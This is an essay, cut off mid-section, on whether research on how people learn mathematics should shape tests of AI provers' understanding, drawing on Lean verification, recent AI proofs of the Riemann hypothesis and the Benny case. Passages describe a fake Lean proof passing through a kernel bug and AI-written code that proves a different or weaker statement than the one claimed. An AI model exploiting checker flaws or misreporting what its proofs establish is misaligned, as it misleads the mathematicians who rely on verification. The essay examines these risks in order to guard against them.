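# Should Research on How People Learn Mathematics Shape Tests of Understanding in AI?

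## What it means to understand a proof, and how AI systems produce them

An AI prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs, in ordinary language or in code. Whether such systems understand what they prove is an open question, and there is no obvious way to find out. One proposal is to borrow from psychology and mathematics education, where researchers have long studied how people learn number concepts, how they read proofs, and how a teacher can tell a student who understands from one who has memorised.

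The question became pressing in 2026. In October the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, by the count in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). After that release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and published the proof as computer code with no paper in English. Computers confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ends with the hope that mathematicians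 will help explain the new ideas in the proof.

### Informal and formal proofs

A proof is an argument that a mathematical statement must be true, given the definitions and established results. Nearly every proof in a journal or textbook is informal, meaning that its author writes for human readers and leaves the routine steps to them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), say that such proofs are full of gaps and tacit assumptions, depend on what the mathematical community already knows, and fairly often contain small errors.

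A formal proof is written in a logical language in which every step follows a stated rule, down to the foundations of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a person could in theory check such a proof by hand, but it has so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking. Formalisation, the translation of an informal statement or proof into a formal one, used to be very slow. Hales estimates that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 human work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines.

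On the standard view among philosophers, which Avigad (2026) sets out in *Mathematical Understanding*, an informal proof is correct if it gives proper grounds for thinking that a formal one exists. But the formal proof may be enormously long, and a single error would ruin it, so it is hard to see how a page of prose could make anyone confident that it exists. Avigad answers that mathematicians gain this confidence by understanding the proof rather than by checking it formally. If that is right, understanding has been essential to human mathematics, because for most of its history it was also how people judged correctness. With proof-checking software, people can establish that a proof is correct without understanding it.

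Lean is the best known such program among mathematicians. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, its creator, notes that definitions and proofs share the same language. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for beginners, starts with the theorem that 2 equals 2:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

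The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `by`. Here the proof is only `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal and marks the work as unfinished. Replacing it with `rfl` (short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself) gives a real proof. For harder theorems, the author writes a series of commands called tactics, which break the goal into smaller goals until none remain. Lean turns these into one fully spelled-out object, a proof term, and a small program called the kernel checks that term against the rules of the logic.

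Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. It checks a proof the same way whether a professor or an AI prover wrote it, which is why *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), calls the design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics. The kernel might contain a bug, so Lean's developers recommend exporting a proof and running several independent checkers on it, according to *Riemann con leche* by Breitner (2026), who built one of those checkers.

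But a checker can't verify that a statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example in two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. The statement still compiles. No proof of it would, but a person has to notice that it is the wrong statement. Much of the work of avoiding such mistakes goes into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count.

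### How an AI prover is made

Current AI provers start from a large language model, which is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. At each point in a passage, the network assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and training adjusts its values to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Because the text includes a great deal of mathematics, the trained network can write a plausible continuation of a half-written proof.

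Plausible text may still be wrong. As recently as April 2026, Avigad wrote that chatbots asked for help with a theorem often gave answers that were not quite correct but still helpful, because they were better at suggesting a strategy than at carrying it out. One remedy is to have a language model sketch the proof and conventional logical software fill in the details, as in an early system called *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. Another is to have the model write out its intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers found around 2022 to improve results dramatically.

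The larger change came from reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that whatever produced the successful attempts becomes more likely. This requires problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The check can compare a numerical answer with the known one, or use Lean to verify a proof. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to write Lean proofs this way, and Avigad counts it as the first prover to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. One model generated problems while another learned to solve them, moving from easy ones to hard ones, and no person had to judge the results.

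Neither stage of training aims at understanding directly. Prediction rewards likely text, and reinforcement learning rewards a proof that passes the check, even if it is ugly or roundabout. Something like a grasp of the ideas could still develop, since ideas are useful for finding proofs. An early study that Avigad cites may support this. A model first trained on informal text from the internet became better at constructing formal proofs in Lean, a task governed entirely by rules. But the higher success rate does not show what the model learned from that text, and it might have learned a large stock of familiar moves.

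### One theorem, two proofs

An example from Avigad shows what a proof can offer beyond correctness. The ancient Greek mathematician Diophantus observed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if x and y are each the sum of the squares of two whole numbers, then so is xy.

The elementary proof expands brackets. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then

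xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c².

Subtract 2abcd and add it back again, which changes nothing:

xy = (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²).

Each bracket is now a perfect square, so

xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

For 5 × 13, take a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2. Then ac − bd = 6 − 2 = 4 and ad + bc = 4 + 3 = 7, and 4² + 7² = 16 + 49 = 65.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check every line of this proof and still find the result mysterious. The only apparent reason to subtract 2abcd and add it back is that it works. In *identities*, a thread in the Lean community's chat archive, Bryan Gin-ge Chen (2020) lists this identity among several that a single tactic, `ring`, can prove. `ring` carries out routine algebra automatically, so the entire Lean proof can be one word long. That proof is valid, but nobody could learn from it why the theorem holds.

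The other proof uses a larger number system, the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are ordinary whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The other square root of −1 is −i, and replacing i by −i throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. Making this swap in a number α = a + bi gives its conjugate, α* = a − bi. Because the swap keeps calculations correct, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, or (αβ)* = α*β*.

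Next, define the norm of α as α times its conjugate:

N(α) = αα* = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − i²b² = a² + b².

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. And norms multiply:

N(αβ) = αβ · α*β* = αα* · ββ* = N(α)N(β).

The proof now takes one line. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

In the numerical case, 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i. Their product is (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 6 + 4i + 3i + 2i² = 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7² = 65. The expressions ac − bd and ad + bc in the first proof are the real part of this product and the coefficient of i. Mathlib's *Identities*, the library page that records the theorem, includes a remark that the theorem's signs match those from multiplying two complex numbers. Complex multiplication also explains Diophantus's second way of writing 65, as 8² + 1², because 13 is also the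 norm of 3 − 2i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

Both proofs establish the same fact with the same certainty. Avigad reports that readers of the second typically have an "aha" moment, and that even experts feel some warmth towards it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described the missing element in a passage from *Science and Method* (1908) that Avigad quotes. Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each logical step is correct. He thought most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another", and do not believe they have understood while the order seems arbitrary. Avigad also reports a more precise version of this idea from the philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, who hold that understanding a proof means seeing it as the execution of a rational plan and being able to reconstruct how someone could have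 arrived at it.

Proof validation means judging whether a purported proof is correct, while proof comprehension means grasping what a proof says and how it works. Lean validates formal proofs more reliably than any person. What would count as comprehension, in a person or a machine, depends on what understanding is.

### What understanding might consist in

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, provides a framework for this question without defending any one answer. It begins with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one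 test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right while LOOK-UP gets 83%.

Two invented scientists disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, holding that performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, and treats the test scores as indirect evidence at best. They accept all the same facts but disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is merely evidence of it, and no further score on the same test could settle that.

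Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding is a matter of a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. In one study of such properties, researchers trained a language model on legal sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then recovered the state of the board and the rules of the game from inside the network. In another, a system trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, so it is risky to infer a good internal model from good answers. One difficulty for the account is that it is hard to say which internal properties matter. The methods for detecting them are also not always reliable, and a representation that never affects what a system does would hardly amount to understanding.

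On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Someone who cares only about abilities can still prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP if the ability in question extends to new cases, because EQUATION will produce an answer for a time that is missing from the table and LOOK-UP will not. But any test covers only a finite number of the indefinitely many cases that an ability covers. Performance can also mislead, especially once developers have optimised a system for the measure that is meant to reveal its ability.

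Chen and colleagues then describe two demands that one might add to either account. The first is historical, and requires that the model or ability came about through the right kind of contact with the thing understood. For example, an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex might have ended up in exactly the same internal state if it had treated a different but very similar Alex. If the system seems to understand only the Alex it has dealt with, understanding must depend partly on history. The second demand is for the relevant experience, since perhaps nobody who has never felt love fully understands what love is. In mathematics the obvious candidate is the "aha" moment, but it would make a poor test, because the feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide to real understanding even in people, and there is no agreed way to measure experience in a machine.

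Suppose an AI prover writes out the Gaussian proof without a mistake. The proof is standard and has surely appeared in training text many times, so the prover may be doing roughly what LOOK-UP does. A better test would change the problem. The prover could be asked whether the theorem still holds for numbers of the form x² + 2y². It does, and the Gaussian proof shows why, because the same argument works with a square root of −2 in place of i. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². The prover could also be asked about sums of three squares. The theorem fails there, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares. Someone who had only memorised the original proof would have no particular reason to expect either answer.

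Questions like these test transfer, the use of an idea learned in one setting to solve a problem in another. On an ability-based account, answering a wide enough range of them counts as understanding the theorem, at least to some degree. On a model-based account, it is only a reason to suspect that the prover has the right internal structure. Both accounts require questions that are new to the prover, which are hard to find. For example, the version with x² + 2y² is a case of a more general identity already in Mathlib.

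Whether "the AI" understands a proof could also depend on which system is being tested. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a trained model on its own, a model with access to tools, and a larger unit that may include a person. A language model that can run Lean might find and correct mistakes it would otherwise leave in a proof, and a mathematician working with the model might supply the plan it lacks.

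The same evidence can also support different conclusions about a person and a machine. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, partly because graduates who score well usually have relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10%, but it had no legal experience, and the exam may not have tested the same ability in it. Chen and colleagues conclude that anyone who infers understanding from a score should state the assumptions behind that inference and check that they hold for machines.

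### Four views on testing AI provers

There are four main views on how to judge AI provers. The first is that once a computer has verified a proof, and people have confirmed that it proves the intended statement, mathematics needs no further test of whether the prover understood it. The second is that research on how people learn numbers and proofs has already found ways to tell real understanding from imitation, and that designers of AI tests should use them. The third, a version of which Avigad defends, is that understanding is a matter of what a reasoner can do with mathematics, whether or not it learns or works as a person does. The fourth, which De Toffoli and Duede represent, is that a proof has to be something people can share and follow, so an AI prover should be judged by the insight its proofs give to human readers.

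## The view that a checked proof is enough

The case for judging AI provers by verified proofs alone combines arguments from different people, not all of whom accept the whole case. Hales, for instance, writes that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". That is a reason to put verification first, but it doesn't establish that verification is the only thing worth testing.

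### Why a checker is hard to fool

Prose can persuade a reader for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Finding the mistake takes experts a good deal of time. On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours later Vakil added a note that several people, with help from AI models, had found problems in the draft.

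AI-written prose deserves at least as much suspicion, because training on text rewards plausible writing even when the mathematics is wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers over a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. A Lean proof that depended on the wrong sign would not have compiled.

People can also accept a verdict from Lean without agreeing on what understanding is. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could not agree about LOOK-UP and EQUATION, but they could both accept Lean's verdict, because it depends only on the proof and not on what goes on inside the prover.

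A formal proof is also hard to fake. Students can pass many exams by memorising answers, but there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorise, and a checker rejects a proof that nearly works. To cheat, a prover would have to exploit a fault in the checker or substitute a different theorem for the intended one. Both are possible, and mathematicians now have routine ways to look for them.

### Knowledge from an opaque machine

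Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, support part of this view on philosophical grounds. They ask whether a person can know a mathematical fact a priori, meaning by reason alone and not by observation, simply because a computer has output it.

Their starting case is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 particular graphs (networks of points and lines) and checked each one by computer. No person could follow the whole calculation. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment and that knowledge of the theorem was empirical, because it rested on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims.

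Duede and Davey side instead with another philosopher, Tyler Burge, who compared such programs to memory. Mathematicians in the middle of a proof often recall that they have already proved a lemma, and carry on. They may rely on memory unless they have a reason to doubt it, and doing so is not an experiment on their own brains. They infer the theorem from the reasoning they remember, without any premise about how reliable their memories are. Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, since it did what they would have done by hand, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was working on and how far it had got. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent.

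A trained neural network is not transparent. Suppose one has learned to recognise four-colourable graphs, has never made a mistake, and judges all 1,834 graphs to be four-colourable. Its record gives strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but nobody can say how it evaluated any of the graphs, so it has not carried out anybody's reasoning for them. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. People might reasonably believe the genius because of past successes, but Duede and Davey do not count that belief as mathematical knowledge.

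They get around the problem by having the opaque machine store its proof in a form that a transparent program can check, inference by inference, as a person would. If that program finds no errors, people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even if nobody could ever read the proof or understand the process that produced it.

The argument is good, and it supports the first view better than the prover's track record does. But its conclusion is about knowing that a theorem is true, and it doesn't follow that the machine or the person who runs the checker understands the theorem. Duede evidently sees the difference, having since co-written the article that calls the Riemann proof an empty triumph.

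### Two releases

OpenAI's October release and Alpöge's November proof are the main test cases for this view, and they came with quite different amounts of checking.

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, citing the company, that the model tackled roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, on average. OpenAI warned in the accompanying notes that results without a formalisation might contain errors and that the degree of verification varied, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*. These claims concern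 the model's output, computing use and reliability, and don't establish what it understood.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no explanatory comments. According to Maier, volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code. Alpöge first said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which is not much easier to read.

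In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement in which Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge is the person best placed to judge Claude's understanding of the proof, but he admits, as Maier notes, that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The Lean and Mathlib communities said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. It answers four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared.

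### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard advises people who hear that a theorem is correct because somebody "checked it in Lean". He says the code contains real evidence, but if an AI system wrote the code, people need to run some tests before they rely on it.

For the Riemann hypothesis, it was fairly easy to check that the formal statement matches the informal one. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. In Mathlib's version, if s is a complex number where the zeta function equals zero, and s is neither one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on nor the exceptional point 1, then the real part of s is ½. This fits on one line once the library has defined the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have shaped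 it to suit the proof.

Other statements are much harder to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 hold the essential definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable evidence, since a mistake that made the statement false would have made it unprovable, but a mistake that left it true and weaker than intended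 could go unnoticed.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13%, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. It had supplied "some Lean code which goes with this paper", in Buzzard's paraphrase, so a reader who assumed the code checked the main result would have misread the release.

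Checking that the code compiles can require a powerful computer when the proof is large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day.

**Does the code prove that statement?** A theorem in a file can look right even though a definition behind it has been changed. For example, if a proof's author redefined the zeta function so that it was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would become trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that this statement is identical to the one Alpöge's code proves.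 A related test lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a theorem, in case somebody has added one that assumes the conclusion. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms behind Alpöge's five main theorems. The theorems include a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which here covers Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families that the name sometimes includes.

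A false proof can pass Lean's checks by exploiting a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs, and this has already happened once. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did an independent checker called nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check the type of one expression, and that the fake proof put a faulty term there. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

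That both checkers failed is worrying, because independent checking is the main defence against such bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. De Moura's account is more reassuring, because the two programs had unrelated bugs and the one in nanoda had already been fixed. The fake got through only because the copy of nanoda was a week old. I find de Moura's point stronger, though it assumes that people keep their checkers up to date.

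Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Con-leche took just over three minutes to accept the whole Riemann proof on Sutherland's machine. Breitner, who supervised the work, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

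Duede and Davey argue that people may trust a transparent checker as long as they have no reason to doubt it. The Collatz episode gave people such a reason in July 2026, and removing it took repairs and new checkers. Very little doubt remains about the Riemann proof. Maier quotes Sutherland as putting the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero". Buzzard says nobody had yet run all the tests on much of OpenAI's release, although he had no reason to expect failures.

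### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even if all four answers are yes, an accompanying paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and the proof they gave to ChatGPT was

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, because both factors are nonnegative.

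The theorem is true, but this proof is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the proof's factorisation equals −1. The correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), proves the theorem because a square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1. When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Anyone who assumed that the original argument was correct because the Lean code compiled would have accepted a wrong proof.

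The same kind of mismatch occurs in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time, and published it as a paper and as Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the paper is wrong, but they say it still needs the scrutiny any other paper would get.

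They also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem). That result concerns all possible texts. We cannot infer from it, or from a few examples, how often a translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

A defender of the first view can accept all of this and still argue that we should judge the theorem rather than the paper. Torres observes that the Riemann proof avoids the problem because there was no written proof that could differ from the code. But when a written argument does exist, it is the most direct evidence of whether the prover can explain its work, and Lean does not check it.

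### What a checker leaves unmeasured

On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and a person or an AI had to work out what could be removed. Yet the kernel accepts both proofs equally, so its verdict does not show whether there is more understanding behind one than the other.

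The checker's verdict also does not show how often a prover fails. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and if each of the 372 families answers one of them, it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkable rate for research problems, but it comes from OpenAI's account of the attempts and could not be worked out by checking the successes. Checking a proof does not show who contributed what, either. Alpöge spent weeks guiding Claude towards the right setting, but the Lean code would be just as valid if he had done none of the work or nearly all of it.

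Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking assumptions and proves none of them outright. The draft is dated two days after the release, so it is weak evidence of how well these systems could explain the proof with more time. But the formal proof was already complete, so a perfect score on formal proof evidently did not bring immediate success at explanation.

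On this view, understanding does not need to be measured if a proof has been checked. According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results hold if it is true, whether or not anyone understands why. Volunteers have already combined the new proof with an earlier formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors, and they could do so without following its argument. For someone who values mathematics for its reliability, as Hales does, providing results that others can rely on is most of a proof's purpose.

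People who worry about dangerous AI have a different reason to look at results. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of advanced AI, who calls the Riemann hypothesis the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky says that with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Naming the problem beforehand largely answers that objection. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", and he makes no claim about understanding in reaching this conclusion. His prediction leaves out whatever cannot be tested so definitely, which may include good explanations.

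A more ambitious reply is that any understanding worth having will show up in further theorems, which Lean can check too. If we want to know whether a prover has grasped the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares, we can ask it for a formal proof of the version with x² + 2y². This would be a fair test of whether it can solve the new problem. But the new theorem also follows from an identity:

(a² + 2b²)(c² + 2d²) = (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)².

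Once a prover has written that line, `ring` can finish the proof. Lean would accept it whether the prover found the line by carrying the Gaussian idea over to the new case, remembered the formula, or tried combinations until one worked.

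## The view that AI should face tests built from human learning

A teacher can't tell from a page of correct answers how the pupil got them, and similarly, a proof that Lean accepts doesn't show how an AI prover found it. Education researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Supporters of the second view want designers of AI tests to use what those researchers learned, starting with the finding that a pupil can do well on tests while holding badly wrong ideas.

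### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old whose teacher thought him one of her best pupils in mathematics. In Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), children worked alone through a fixed sequence of skills. An aide marked their tests against an answer key, and a child who scored at least 80% could move on. Benny had used IPI since second grade and was among the fastest in his class. Erlwanger had come to the school to help struggling pupils, and talked to Benny mainly because Benny was willing to talk.

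Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting a decimal point in the sum. He got 1.2 for 2/10, because 2 + 10 = 12, and 1.5 for 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4. He saw that different fractions gave the same decimal and didn't think anything was wrong.

Another of his rules was harder to catch. To add .3 and .4, he added 3 and 4, counted two decimal places in the question, and put two in the answer, which gave .07 instead of .7. Counting decimal places is the correct rule for multiplication, where it gave him 8 × .4 = 3.2, so a page of multiplication exercises would not have exposed his mistake.

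The answer key made things worse. Benny knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, but the key listed only one of them, so the aide marked the other wrong. He correctly concluded that the key left out some right answers, then assumed that his other rejected answers were right too. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the key's answers and changed his own to match. He told Erlwanger it was "like a wild goose chase".

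Erlwanger found all this by asking Benny how he got his answers, without teaching him or hinting at which were correct. He then changed the numbers and asked again. Benny's rules gave consistent results, so Benny wasn't guessing. The rules were also hard to change. Erlwanger worked with him twice a week during eight weeks of visits, and five weeks later Benny could write 8/100 as .08 but still thought .3 + .4 was .07. A tape measure did trouble him, because he and a friend were 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm tall, which made 303.0 cm together, but his rule gave 30.30.

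Benny is one boy on one course, so we can't infer from his case how many successful pupils are like him. But it shows that a pupil can do well on tests while seriously misunderstanding the mathematics.

Researchers usually describe such cases by separating procedural from conceptual knowledge. Crooks and Alibali (2014) report that procedural knowledge is typically defined as knowledge of the steps or actions that solve a problem. Conceptual knowledge is knowledge of the principles and relationships behind the steps, including why a method works and when it applies. Benny knew plenty of procedures but had little idea what a decimal was. A pupil who knew that .3 means three tenths would see that adding four tenths to it can't give seven hundredths. The two kinds of knowledge tend to occur together, and psychologists have had trouble building tests that measure one without the other. Still,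 a pupil can in principle complete routine exercises using procedures alone, so a test of concepts needs to include unfamiliar questions or ask for reasons. *SenseMath* (2026) applies the distinction to language models by testing whether they can tell when an arithmetic shortcut applies, as well as whether they can carry it out.

Reinforcement learning resembles Benny's classroom because it strengthens whatever produced answers that passed an automatic check. The resemblance is closest when the check compares a final answer with a key. It is weaker for formal proof, because the proof checker Lean would reject Benny's rule for adding decimals. But an AI prover whose work passes Lean could still lack a conceptual understanding of why its method works or where else it would work.

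### What cognitive scientists recommend

Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Mathematics*, make the general case for bringing cognitive science into mathematical AI. They accept that benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, are useful, but argue that human mathematicians do far more than any fixed set of problems can capture. They discuss several human capacities that they think AI researchers should study.

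People can learn mathematics from a few examples rather than millions, though they may need to think about each one for a long time. This matters in obscure branches of mathematics, where few texts exist. People also have concepts that go beyond definitions. A mathematician can give examples and counterexamples of a concept and say how it relates to others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that years of practice give mathematicians a mental model of mathematics in which they can try out possibilities. Their example is the question of whether P = NP, which asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody has proved the answer, but most people believe it is no, partly because a yes would have so many strange consequences.

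Zhang and colleagues also stress planning. People break a problem into smaller goals, change course when they are stuck, and sometimes invent new problems. They also explain things to others and to themselves, which helps them learn and exposes gaps in what they know. Zhang and colleagues deny that a language model does the same when it writes out its reasoning, because people explain things to themselves out of a desire to understand. It is hard to see how to test a machine for that desire, but a test could check whether explaining a solution helps a model with the next problem.

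Their picture of AI performance is badly out of date. They wrote that language models did worse at mathematics than in fields such as medicine and law, but since then Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They also described models as passive systems that learn from a body of text and then respond to the problems they are given, which is too simple now that models are also trained with reinforcement learning. But the recent proofs don't demonstrate every capacity on their list. Today's AI provers still start from enormous amounts of text, so their success doesn't show that they can learn from a few examples. Claude also didn't have to come up with the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The capacities on the list may still be worth testing, but people can no longer argue for the tests on the ground that AI is bad at mathematics.

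Researchers have taken up this programme unevenly. *Foundation of Intelligence* (2025), a survey that sorts AI work on word problems by the human abilities involved, found that most of that work dealt with understanding the problem and organising a solution, and much less with critical thinking or learning new knowledge.

### CogMath

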